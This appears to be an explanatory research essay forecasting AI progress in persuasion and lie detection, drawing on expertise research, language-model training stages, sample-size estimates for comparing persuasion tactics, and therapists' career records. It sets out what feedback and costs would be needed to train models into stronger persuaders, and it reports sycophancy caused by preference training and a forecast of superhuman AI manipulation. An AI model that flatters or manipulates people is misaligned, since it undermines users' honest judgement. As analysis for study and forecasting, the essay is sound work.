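# Forecasting how fast AI will improve at persuasion and lie detection, from what builds these skills in people

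## The forecasting question and the conditions under which practice builds skill

Persuasion is using communication to change what another person believes or does. Lie detection is judging whether a person is telling the truth. Campaigners, salespeople, therapists and negotiators persuade for a living, while police officers, judges and auditors have to decide whom to believe. Researchers now also test AI language models on both tasks. These models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Forecasters disagree about how good the models will become, and how soon.

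Practice often fails to make people more skilled. This weakens a common argument that AI will progress rapidly because, unlike any human persuader, it can practise on millions of conversations. Some professionals improve for decades, while others with equally long careers perform no better than newcomers. Psychologists can explain much of the difference by features of the work, chiefly whether anything observable predicts the result and whether the worker finds out what the result was. If those features affect learning in general, and not only in humans, they should help predict how fast AI will improve at persuasion and lie detection. This is an inference by analogy and could fail, because a machine may learn from evidence too weak for a person to use, and it starts out trained on more text than any apprentice has read.

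### Persuading, deceiving and detecting lies

Persuading means moving a listener towards a view or an action, by honest means or otherwise. Researchers usually measure the persuasive effect, which is the average shift in attitude or behaviour, in percentage points, that a conversation causes compared with a control conversation. An experimenter might ask people how far they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, randomly assign some to discuss it and others to discuss something unrelated, and then ask again. If the first group moves nine points on average and the control group moves two, the persuasive effect is seven points. The control group is needed because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the persuader. A canvasser has no control group, so she sees whether a voter came to agree with her but never learns what that voter would have thought without her.

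Deceiving means causing someone to believe what the speaker knows to be false. It overlaps with persuading, but an honest advocate persuades without deceiving, and a seller who hides a defect deceives without arguing for anything. A fair measure of skill at deceiving compares how often listeners believe a speaker's false statements with how often they believe the same speaker's true ones. Counting only the believed lies would overstate the skill of anyone speaking to a trusting audience, which believes most of what it hears.

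Scoring lie detection requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which statements were lies. Accuracy alone can mislead because it depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. Laboratory studies often use half lies and half truths, so guessing scores 50%, and most people do little better. If only 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, a judge who believes every statement will be 95% accurate but catch no lies. With the same statements, a detector that catches 80% of the lies and wrongly flags 20% of the truths will flag 40 lies and 190 true statements, so about five in six of its accusations will be false. Careful studies therefore report the share of lies caught and the share of truths wrongly flagged separately.

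Liars also have an advantage in learning. A liar knows which of his statements were false and often sees quickly whether the listener acted on them. A listener who was fooled usually doesn't find out, because he has no reason to check.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

The best-known statement of when experience produces skill came from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein had studied fire commanders, who typically thought of a single course of action and turned out to need no other. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried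 to explain why both observations were correct.

They began from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This recognition can be accurate only if the environment offers valid cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Experts don't have to be able to name the cues. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back, but at first could not say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a set of signs the nurses had used, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

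Kahneman and Klein call an environment valid if it has stable relationships either between cues and later events or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. Lie detection depends on the first kind, since it needs cues in a person's words or manner that reliably accompany lying, while persuasion depends on the second, since it needs cues about the listener that reliably predict how they will respond to a given argument. An environment could easily provide the cues for persuasion but not those for lie detection.

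A chess master has stored an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, usually over a decade of serious play, and the patterns stay useful because a strong move in a given position remains strong. A stock picker may work as hard for as long but has almost nothing to learn from the experience, because if public information could predict that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid up the price. A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as high-validity because a good player finds better bets, even without winning every hand. Persuasion is probably more like poker than chess, because a well-chosen argument improves the odds with a given listener but can still fail.

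Their article also draws on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by whether experience had produced expertise. It had for livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges and grain inspectors, but not for clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors or intelligence analysts. Most of the second group judge or predict people. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in the review chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, suggest that much human behaviour is hard to predict because many hidden factors determine it. If so, persuasion and lie detection may be hard to master, but Shanteau's review doesn't show that people are unpredictable in principle. Jobs in the second group also tend to provide poor feedback (a clinical psychologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was right), so it is hard to tell how much each problem limits expertise.

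Sorting whole occupations is too coarse. Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals are normally skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Larrick and Feiler point out that financial analysts can value a company well and still be unable to predict changes in its share price. In the example closest to lie detection, auditors may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker on signs of fraud. The evidence for that example is only a personal communication from Shanteau, but the general point explains some apparent contradictions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on using experts to evaluate AI, lists intelligence analysis and legal reasoning among the fields where important tasks may meet the 2009 conditions, although analysts and court judges are on Shanteau's poor list. Both can be right if they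 refer to different tasks. For a forecast about AI, this means that fluent writing or strong exam results are weak evidence that a model can change a voter's mind, and skill at changing minds is weak evidence that it can spot liars.

Experts' confidence doesn't establish that they are skilled. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, and weak evidence can seem very consistent when it repeats itself. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make a forecast every day and learn the next day whether it rained. An interrogator's certainty that a suspect is lying deserves weight only if someone has checked a series of similar judgements against the facts.

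These conditions describe people, and Kahneman and Klein give a reason why machines might be partly exempt from them. They cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with mechanical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The formulas did well largely because the cues were poor. Statistical analysis can find a weak regularity that a person would miss, and a formula applies it the same way every time, whereas a person's judgement of the same case varies from day to day. So an algorithm may succeed in a low-validity field where human experts fail, although weak cues support only modest accuracy however consistently it uses them. Building the algorithm also requires a body of similar cases, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, and conditions that will not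 soon change. In lie detection, the criterion is the ground truth about whether someone lied, which is scarce.

The parallel between people and machines looks close where the cues are strong. *Bongard* (2026), a paper on machine intuition, links the 2009 conditions to a finding that a neural network trained on chess positions can play at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. This is recognition in much the sense Simon meant, though chess is about the most regular environment there is.

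### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is prompt, complete and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is delayed, partial or misleading. His standard example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York physician's practice. The physician was known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He examined each patient's tongue by hand and predicted typhoid, and he was nearly always right because his hands spread the infection from patient to patient. He had plenty of practice and quick feedback, but they strengthened his belief in a worthless method.

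The later paper *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by separating the setting where a person learns from the setting where the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. The paper's running example is a manager who uses a test to select staff. If the manager hires only people with high scores, nobody sees how the low scorers would have performed. If the new recruits get excellent mentors, their success will make the test seem useful whether or not it is. And if the local university lowers its standards, the manager's experience with past applicants will not represent the new ones.

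The same problems arise in lie detection and persuasion. A detective who investigates only the suspects he distrusts will discover some of the lies he suspected but almost none of the ones he believed, just as the manager never sees the rejected candidates at work. A questioner who treats people with suspicion may make honest ones nervous and then take the nervousness as proof, which is the same mistake the typhoid doctor made. Incomplete feedback can also lead persuaders to overrate their own performance, as Larrick and Feiler note of negotiators.

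The difference between random and systematic error matters for the argument from millions of conversations. Hogarth and colleagues accept that a kind environment with enough noise may allow worse predictions than some wicked ones. That noise averages out as cases accumulate, but a systematic mismatch remains, and they warn that larger samples might not help. If a million cases are selected in the same misleading way, the large sample mainly makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

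Larrick and Feiler give the video game as the kindest learning environment, with regular rules, instant results, a great many attempts and very little penalty for failure. An AI system that practises persuasion on a simulated listener, another language model playing the person to be persuaded, is in a very similar environment. The feedback within the simulation may be perfect, but whether the skill carries over to people depends on how closely the simulated listener responds as they do. The system can't establish that by practising more in the simulation.

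Conversations with real users give less clear feedback. *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025), which applies Hogarth's distinction to AI agents, gives the example of a user who simply leaves. The user could be dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and the record doesn't show which. But a system that cannot interpret a departure may still learn from a better signal, such as users' answers to a follow-up question about what they now believe, if someone collects them. The paper's claim that language models have no way to cope with wicked environments therefore goes too far.

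Good feedback does not guarantee learning either. The course text *Expertise* describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which 72 business students made 20 successive offers for a company of unknown value and saw the result each time. In the standard version of the problem, the company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, and the seller, who knows its value, accepts any offer that covers it. If the value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 and the seller accepts an offer of 60, the company is worth 30 to the seller on average and so 45 to the buyer, an average loss of 15. Any offer above zero loses money on average, so the best offer is zero. Only 5 of the 72 students learned this, even though the feedback was immediate and accurate. Twenty rounds is little practice, though, and about one accepted offer in three makes money, which is often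 enough for people to keep using a losing strategy.

### Deliberate practice

If feedback alone is not enough for people to improve, how they practise may determine whether they do. In 1993 Anders Ericsson and two colleagues proposed that expert performance comes mainly from deliberate practice, which means repeated exercises aimed at a specific weakness, with feedback and correction. They distinguished it from work, which people do for reward, and from play. A therapist seeing a full list of clients is working, and may go years without any deliberate practice. In Ericsson's study of violinists, the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, compared with about 7,800 for the good players and 4,600 for the least accomplished.

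To see whether this held more widely, Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies covering 11,135 people. They asked how much of the variation in performance between people went with variation in accumulated practice, a figure one gets by squaring the correlation between the two. The corrected results appear in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*. Practice accounted for 24% of the variation in games, 23% in music and 20% in sports, but only 5% in education and 1% in the professions. Overall the figure was 14%. (The originally published figures differ by a point or two.)

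The 2014 analysis also graded activities by how predictable their conditions are. Practice accounted for 24% of the variation in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions would suggest. This result is the more useful one for forecasting because a forecaster can check how predictable a new task is.

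The figure for the professions needs more caution than it usually gets. It comes from seven results covering 321 people in computer programming, military flying, football refereeing and insurance selling. Only the insurance sellers had to persuade anybody, and there were no therapists, negotiators or interrogators. Practice explained 20% of the variation in performance in studies that interviewed people about their past, but 5% in studies where people logged their practice as they went, so faulty memory may have inflated the larger numbers.

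Practice can also be useful even when the percentage is low. Hambrick and colleagues distinguish improvement within one person from differences between people. In one of Ericsson's early studies, a student who trained for more than 200 hours went from remembering 7 random digits to 79. Everyone in a profession could improve that much, and the correlation between practice and performance across the profession could still be zero if people started at different levels or learned at different speeds. The 1% is evidence that hours of practice poorly predict who the best professionals are. Finding out whether a given professional gets better with practice requires following the same people over time.

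Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, saying they didn't measure deliberate practice properly, mostly because no teacher had supervised the practice. A later reanalysis by his own group kept 14 of the studies and estimated that practice explained 61% of the variation in performance, after adjusting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had earlier cited several of the excluded studies in support of his theory. They add that the 61% depends on assuming rather unreliable data, and that it falls to about 46% if the measures of practice and performance each have a reliability of 0.80. Their argument about consistency is the stronger one. Despite disagreeing about the size of the effect, both sides can accept that hours on the job are a poor stand-in for practice with correction.

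### How a language model learns

A language model is trained in several stages, which differ in the kind of feedback they contain. Few developers describe their stages in full, but in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of training a family of models.

In the first stage of training, a model reads text, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and has its internal settings adjusted to make the actual next token more likely. Olmo 3 did this on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and for the larger version this stage and its extensions took about 47 of the 56 days of training. The model doesn't try to persuade anyone during this time, so it gets no feedback on persuading. It does get a written record of other people's attempts, including speeches, negotiation manuals and online arguments in which somebody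 announces a change of mind. Larrick and Feiler describe something similar in human professions, where a medical student starts from the accumulated results of thousands of studies instead of rediscovering them patient by patient. Inherited knowledge also includes mistakes, and they note that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries. Similarly, the text a model learns from includes folklore about how liars behave.

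Everything after this is post-training, which shapes how the model responds. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains in an appendix that in supervised fine-tuning, the model again predicts the next token, but now on pairs of prompts and good responses. It learns to imitate the examples. The model gets no signal about whether a response worked on the person who asked, unless someone chose the examples on that basis.

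Next, the developer trains the model on human ratings. Conventionally, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Human rating is the only standard stage in which a person may react to what the model wrote. But a rater can admire an argument without being persuaded by it, so preference is only an easily collected proxy for the outcome that matters here.

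In practice, preference training may not involve a person's judgment at all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined how Olmo 3's developers assembled their preference data. For 125,000 pairs, they took the preferred answer from a fairly large model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller. For another set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose which answers were preferred. After training on these preferences, the smaller version of Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with its users. So preference training can change how a model treats people even when it doesn't use any listener's reactions. But the result gives no reason to think the model became better at changing people's minds, which is different from agreeing with them.

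The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. When Olmo 3 is trained on mathematics and similar tasks, a fixed rule checks the answer. This provides full outcome feedback, meaning information about whether an attempt worked, and it is as fast and clear as a chess result. But no rule can determine whether a reader will believe an argument. Ettinger and colleagues extended this stage to general conversation, where the score has to come from something other than a simple check of the answer.

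None of these stages normally includes outcome feedback from a real person on persuasion or lying. A developer could add it without changing how the training methods work. The score in reinforcement learning could be the measured change in a listener's opinion, and the examples in fine-tuning could be statements that investigators had already established as true or false. To measure persuasion, the developer would have to find listeners, ask them what they believed before and after, and keep a comparison group. Feedback on lie detection would require finding out independently who had been lying.

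## Theory: how much feedback is needed, and how good it must be

### The argument from parallel practice

In 2023, a forecaster predicting what language models would be like in 2030 argued that they could become far better than people at manipulation. The argument has five steps:

1. Copies of a model are identical, so a developer can add whatever one copy learns to all the others.
2. A developer could have a million copies talking to users at the same time. In one hour they would accumulate a million hours of conversation, or 114 years.
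3. Talking to people teaches a model how to influence them.
4. Human manipulators improve in this way. Con artists are good at tricking people because they have practised on hundreds of victims.
5. A model could practise on thousands of times as many people, so it could become much more skilled than any con artist.

A developer could very likely run this many copies and pool what they learn. Anyone who trains a large model already has enough computers to run a great many copies of it, and training routinely combines what the model learns from very large batches of examples.

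The premise that conversation yields learning has much less support. A con artist finds out after every attempt whether he got the money, but a million hours of chat may contain very little outcome feedback of this kind. Elsewhere in the same essay, the forecaster accepted that AI would speed up a task most if data were quick to collect and success was easy to measure. Hacking meets those conditions because a program can test whether a break-in worked, but the forecaster did not consider whether manipulation meets them too.

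The final step also assumes that skill keeps rising with practice. There may be a skill ceiling, a limit on how well anyone can perform, because part of the outcome depends on chance or on things the persuader can't influence. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as easy to train for, but also gives a reason to expect such a limit, because people should have evolved so that strangers they have no reason to trust can't easily manipulate them.

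### The objection that models barely practise on people

One sceptic replies that current models get almost no practice at influencing people. The models learn about people from text and from reward models built on human preferences. This may teach a model to predict what someone believes or will do, but it doesn't teach the model what would happen if it acted differently. For example, a model might learn from online arguments that replies with links often come before a change of mind. That could be because links persuade, or because people put more effort into a reply when the other person already seems to be wavering. To find out, someone would have to add links to some replies at random and compare the results.

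The sceptic thinks a developer could give a model real practice by hiring a very large number of people, or could use a proxy such as having it persuade other AI systems. The sceptic guesses that good human data would be extremely expensive and that no proxy would be especially good, so even very advanced models would have poor social skills.

The sceptic also names two ways this could be wrong. General intelligence might bring social skill without much practice, or a model might persuade people without much social skill, for instance by knowing more than they do. There is some evidence for both. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models of different sizes the same general chat training, with no practice at persuading. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to build a model added about 1.8 points to its persuasive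 effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat championship debaters but had no advantage over coached ones when limited to human message lengths and writing speeds. This suggests much of the advantage came from how much the AI could write. So a shortage of practice doesn't rule out strong persuasion, but it affects how much further training could improve it.

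### How many conversations it takes to compare two tactics

Suppose a persuader tries two tactics, each on randomly chosen people, to learn which works better. The results will vary widely, mostly because listeners differ. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), conversations meant to debunk a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12 points on average, but 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more. The standard deviation (SD) measures this spread.

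With n conversations per tactic, the difference between the two averages has a typical random error of SD × √(2/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For that, the difference has to be about 2.8 times the typical error, which gives:

n ≈ 15.7 × (SD ÷ difference)²

Assuming an SD of 20 points, detecting a one-point difference takes about 6,300 conversations per tactic, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 250. Halving the difference quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it.

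The assumed SD is realistic. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. One comparison, between 1,396 conversations and 1,081 others, has a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6 points, which implies an SD of about 21 after adjusting for each person's earlier opinion. Donations varied more. When listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, the same calculation gives an SD of about 43 pence, so detecting a one-penny difference would take about 29,000 conversations per tactic.

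The table below uses the SD of 21. The listeners earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so each conversation cost about £2.80 in pay. The three measured differences come from the 2025 experiments.

| Difference | Where a difference of this size occurred | Conversations per tactic | Listeners' pay for both tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | | 280 | £1,600 |
| 2.29 points | Telling the AI to use facts, against a basic instruction to persuade | 1,300 | £7,400 |
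| 1 point | | 6,900 | £39,000 |
| 0.92 points | Telling the AI to use facts, against the next-best strategy | 8,200 | £46,000 |
| 0.43 points | Tailoring the conversation to the listener, against not doing so | 37,000 | £210,000 |
| 0.1 points | | 690,000 | £3.9 million |

Even with perfect feedback, human persuaders would have trouble learning which of two good tactics is better. The median professional canvasser in the 2026 experiments had held about 10,000 conversations in her career. If she had divided them at random between two tactics and measured every result, she could reliably have detected a difference of about 1.2 points. A con artist who tried two approaches on 100 people each, and succeeded about half the time, could detect a difference in his success rate only if it was at least about 20 percentage points. With measured results from a million conversations, an AI could detect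 a difference of 0.12 points. The 2023 forecast is right that volume is a large advantage, provided someone measures the results.

The cost also weakens the sceptic's case. Paying listeners for a million conversations would cost £2.8 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Finding the listeners may be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget, schedule and recruitment site allowed, and in about seven months obtained 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. A developer can't simply reuse their data, because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not let the researchers share most of the transcripts. This is partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive results could help someone train a persuasion model.

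The formula gives only a rough estimate of how much feedback training needs. A training algorithm makes many small adjustments towards whatever scored well, and these can add up to useful learning even when the evidence is too weak to settle any single comparison between tactics. Information about the listeners can also reduce the number of conversations needed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) assumed, when planning its experiment, that information collected beforehand could predict half the variation in people's answers, which halves the number of conversations needed. But a persuader has far more than two tactics to choose from, and the best one may depend on the listener, so training could also need more feedback than the formula suggests.

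### What a cheaper measure costs

A developer could avoid paying listeners by scoring conversations with a proxy. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with the true outcome, and tactics affect the proxy only by affecting that outcome. A tactic that moves the outcome by one SD moves the proxy by only 0.3 SD. The number of conversations needed rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.3², or about eleven, so detecting a one-point difference takes about 77,000 conversations per tactic instead of 6,900. If a properly measured conversation costs £2.80, the proxy still saves money as long as each conversation it scores costs less than about 25 pence.

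But tactics often affect a proxy other than by persuading the user. A joke may raise a user's rating without changing the user's mind. Unlike random noise, this bias doesn't average out as conversations accumulate, and it can make the worse tactic look better.

Even a small bias can reverse the ranking of two similar tactics. If the true difference between them is one point, or about 0.05 SD, a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 shows a difference of only about 0.015 SD. A slightly larger side effect in the opposite direction would outweigh it. A crude proxy may therefore identify a very good tactic but be useless for choosing between two similar ones, however many conversations it scores.

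In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. Across 164 outcomes, the simulated answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones. The average simulated answer also missed the average real answer by 0.35 SD, which makes it about as accurate as asking ten real people, and simulating more people would not improve it. Comparing two tactics may be easier than this suggests, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. A developer needs to know whether the simulation gets the difference between them right.

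### Four defects in feedback

**Delay.** A campaigner may speak to a voter in May to affect a vote in November. She can ask immediately whether the voter agrees with her, but much of the change may not last. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their listeners again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the difference between two tactics shrank in the same proportion, detecting it would take about 46 times as many conversations. About a third of the listeners did not answer the later survey, so a developer would need to start with even more. It could pay for the extra conversations, but it would still have to wait months for the results.

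The immediate result is the obvious substitute, but it could favour tactics that win quick agreement and are soon forgotten. This didn't happen when Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people. The AI kept 14% of its effect, while the human persuaders kept 5%, which was too little to detect. The researchers had thought the AI's effects might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages gave listeners less opportunity to examine its claims. The immediate score may therefore be a reasonable guide, at least for large differences.

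**Selective feedback.** Lie detectors often learn the truth only about people they accuse. Suppose 1,000 travellers tell a customs officer that they have nothing to declare, and 100 of them are lying. One in five looks nervous, among liars and honest travellers alike. The officer searches the 200 nervous travellers, finding about 20 smugglers and missing about 80. Every smuggler she has caught looked nervous, so nervousness seems to her an excellent sign of lying, even though calm travellers are just as likely to lie.

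She would discover her mistake by searching just 100 calm travellers chosen at random, about ten of whom would be smugglers, but not by searching more of the nervous ones. An AI system that learned from her records would need the same random checks, which are hard to arrange when they mean searching, investigating or interrogating people who have given no grounds for suspicion.

**A proxy can reward the wrong thing.** For example, a model can earn high ratings from users by flattering them. Simulated listeners can have the same weakness. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion for others to challenge and mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers asked eight models to play the original poster and judge 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one success and one failure. Between 41% and 46% of the models'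 judgements were wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the errors were systematic. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models, which favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals. A persuader that practised on them could learn to repeat the listener's themes when new material would be more persuasive. Using several models as listeners would not solve this, because they agreed with one another much more than with people.

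Choosing a good simulation is also hard without testing it against real experiments. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a climate experiment. Selecting the instructions that made the simulated answers most like the real ones made the estimated effects of the climate messages less accurate in eight of nine cases. For one model, the error in the estimated effect of the messages on people's actions rose from 8 points to 44.

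Behaviour was the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 to 0.75 in one model's simulated answers, depending on the instructions. A charity that trained a fundraising system on simulated listeners like these might therefore get a system that wins agreement but few donations. Li and Ji used three small models, and stronger ones may do better. But GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models in the Reddit study, agreed only slightly with people.

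There is also serious evidence in favour of simulation. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, so GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. But that correlation includes differences between experiments on quite different subjects, and a simulation could predict those well while failing to predict which of two similar arguments on the same subject is more persuasive. It makes sense for a developer to use simulated listeners to discard weak tactics cheaply, then test the best few on people. Good persuasion data should then cost much less than the sceptic expects.

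Training against a greater variety of simulated listeners may also help. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models trained against a mixture of listeners changed listeners' beliefs more in new cases than models trained only against listeners who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. The new cases also used simulated listeners, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to people.

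**One score for a long conversation.** When a nurse spends half an hour persuading a reluctant parent to vaccinate a child, the nurse can't tell whether citing statistics, telling a story about another family or listening patiently made the difference. An AI system that gets only a single score at the end of a conversation has the same problem. If each of six messages moves listeners by one point, detecting one message's effect takes 36 times as many conversations as detecting the six-point effect of the whole conversation.

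Training on only the final score can also reward the wrong messages. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measured people's opinions after every message from an AI persuader. About half of the people hardly changed their opinions. The others typically moved a long way early on and then drifted part of the way back. A system that received only the final result would reward the later messages, even though people were drifting back during them.

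Asking after each message solves much of the problem, though repeating the question could itself affect how people respond. Another option is to train a reward model to predict the final change from the conversation so far, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025. A single score makes learning slower and more expensive, but unlike selective feedback, it does not have to leave the learner with a false belief.

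### Listeners who adapt

The calculations so far assume that people keep responding in the same way. But listeners, unlike chess positions, can become suspicious of a tactic they have met before, so a persuader relying on last year's data may misjudge how people will respond now.

Some experiments show that people's resistance to AI persuasion can grow. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did an exercise about how language models learn had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI than people who did not, although the result was barely statistically significant. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports that AI is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

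People may be slow to adapt on their own, because they get poor feedback too. In the 2026 experiments, listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues also note that studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

If listeners adapt, quick feedback becomes more valuable. A canvasser needs years to hold 10,000 conversations, and listeners may have changed by the time she has learned from them. A developer who can measure 10,000 conversations in a week can keep up with much faster changes. The developer loses most of this advantage when effects take months to appear, because listeners may have changed again by then.

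## Career records: do therapists, clinicians and campaigners improve with experience?

If the calculations above are right, most people who persuade for a living should improve slowly, because they meet few listeners and rarely measure the results. We can check this against long-run records of their work, the best of which come from psychotherapy. Therapists try to change how patients think and behave, mainly by talking, and many clinics ask patients to fill in the same questionnaire throughout treatment. Therapists have an advantage over canvassers because most patients come wanting to change.

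### Why comparing novices with veterans misleads

The simplest way to study experience is to compare newcomers with veterans, but this can overstate the benefit of experience if weaker performers are more likely to leave. Suppose a firm hires 100 salespeople. Half of them sell to 10% of the customers they meet, half to 20%, and nobody improves. If 40 of the weaker sellers and 10 of the stronger ones leave within five years, the remaining 50 will sell to 18% of the customers they meet, compared with 15% for each new intake. Experience will seem to have raised sales by a fifth.

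Selection can also hide learning. A clinic may send its hardest patients to its senior staff, or lose its best therapists to private practice.

Following the same people over time avoids much of this problem, because it compares each person with their own earlier record. It can still mislead if the work changes. A salesperson sells more in a boom, and a therapist whose patients become more troubled may get worse results even as her skill improves.

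### Therapists' results over several years

In 2016 Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues published *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, which they believed was the first large study to follow the same therapists over time. Earlier studies had compared novices with veterans. A 1995 review found modestly better outcomes for experienced therapists, but most later studies found no advantage over trainees.

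The new data came from the counselling centre of a large American university, where 170 therapists had treated 6,591 patients. The records covered 18 years in total and an average of 4.73 years per therapist. Before every session, patients answered 45 questions about their symptoms, their relationships and how they were coping with work or study. Patients usually saw whichever therapist had a free appointment, so senior staff did not routinely get the hardest cases. Therapists could see the scores as treatment went on, so they got more feedback on outcomes than most therapists do.

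The average patient improved by 0.94 SD. With each year of a therapist's experience, that improvement shrank by 0.012 SD (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.021). Goldberg and colleagues calculate this as one fewer successful outcome a year for every 148 patients. The decline is too small to matter much to patients, but the interval excludes any average improvement in therapists' results with experience. The result held when the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, how long treatment lasted, and the therapist's age and caseload.

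Some therapists did improve. The trend was upward for 67 of the 170, but this probably overstates how many were learning, because half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and a lucky run among so few can look like progress. Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much the trends varied after allowing for this noise. If the true trends follow a bell curve, their estimate implies that about a quarter of the therapists were improving, and even those in the top 2% or 3% gained only about 0.02 SD a year.

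In a survey of more than 4,000 therapists, however, most felt that they had developed over their careers. Other research cited by Goldberg and colleagues suggests that therapists overestimate how effective they are and often fail to notice when a patient is getting worse.

The therapists at the university did get better at keeping patients. The odds that a new patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2% with each year of experience, or what would be 17% over ten years. A patient's failure to return is about the quickest feedback a therapist gets, so therapists are likely to learn from it. The evidence is thin, though, because the trend was not quite statistically significant when the researchers measured experience by patients seen instead of years.

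The data could also have hidden a rise in skill if therapists kept more patients as they gained experience. Goldberg and colleagues measured outcomes only for patients who attended at least three sessions. If experienced therapists kept doubtful patients who would have left a novice before then, they would have had a harder group to treat. Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for the share of patients who left early in each three-month period, and the decline remained.

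Changes in the patients themselves are harder to rule out. Therapists gain experience as the years pass, and the analysis did not adjust for calendar year. University counselling centres have been seeing more students in serious distress, and some of these students may respond less to treatment for reasons not captured by their first questionnaire. The records may also start too late to capture rapid early learning, since the average therapist entered them about five years after starting graduate school. But therapists who entered with less experience did not have a detectably different trend.

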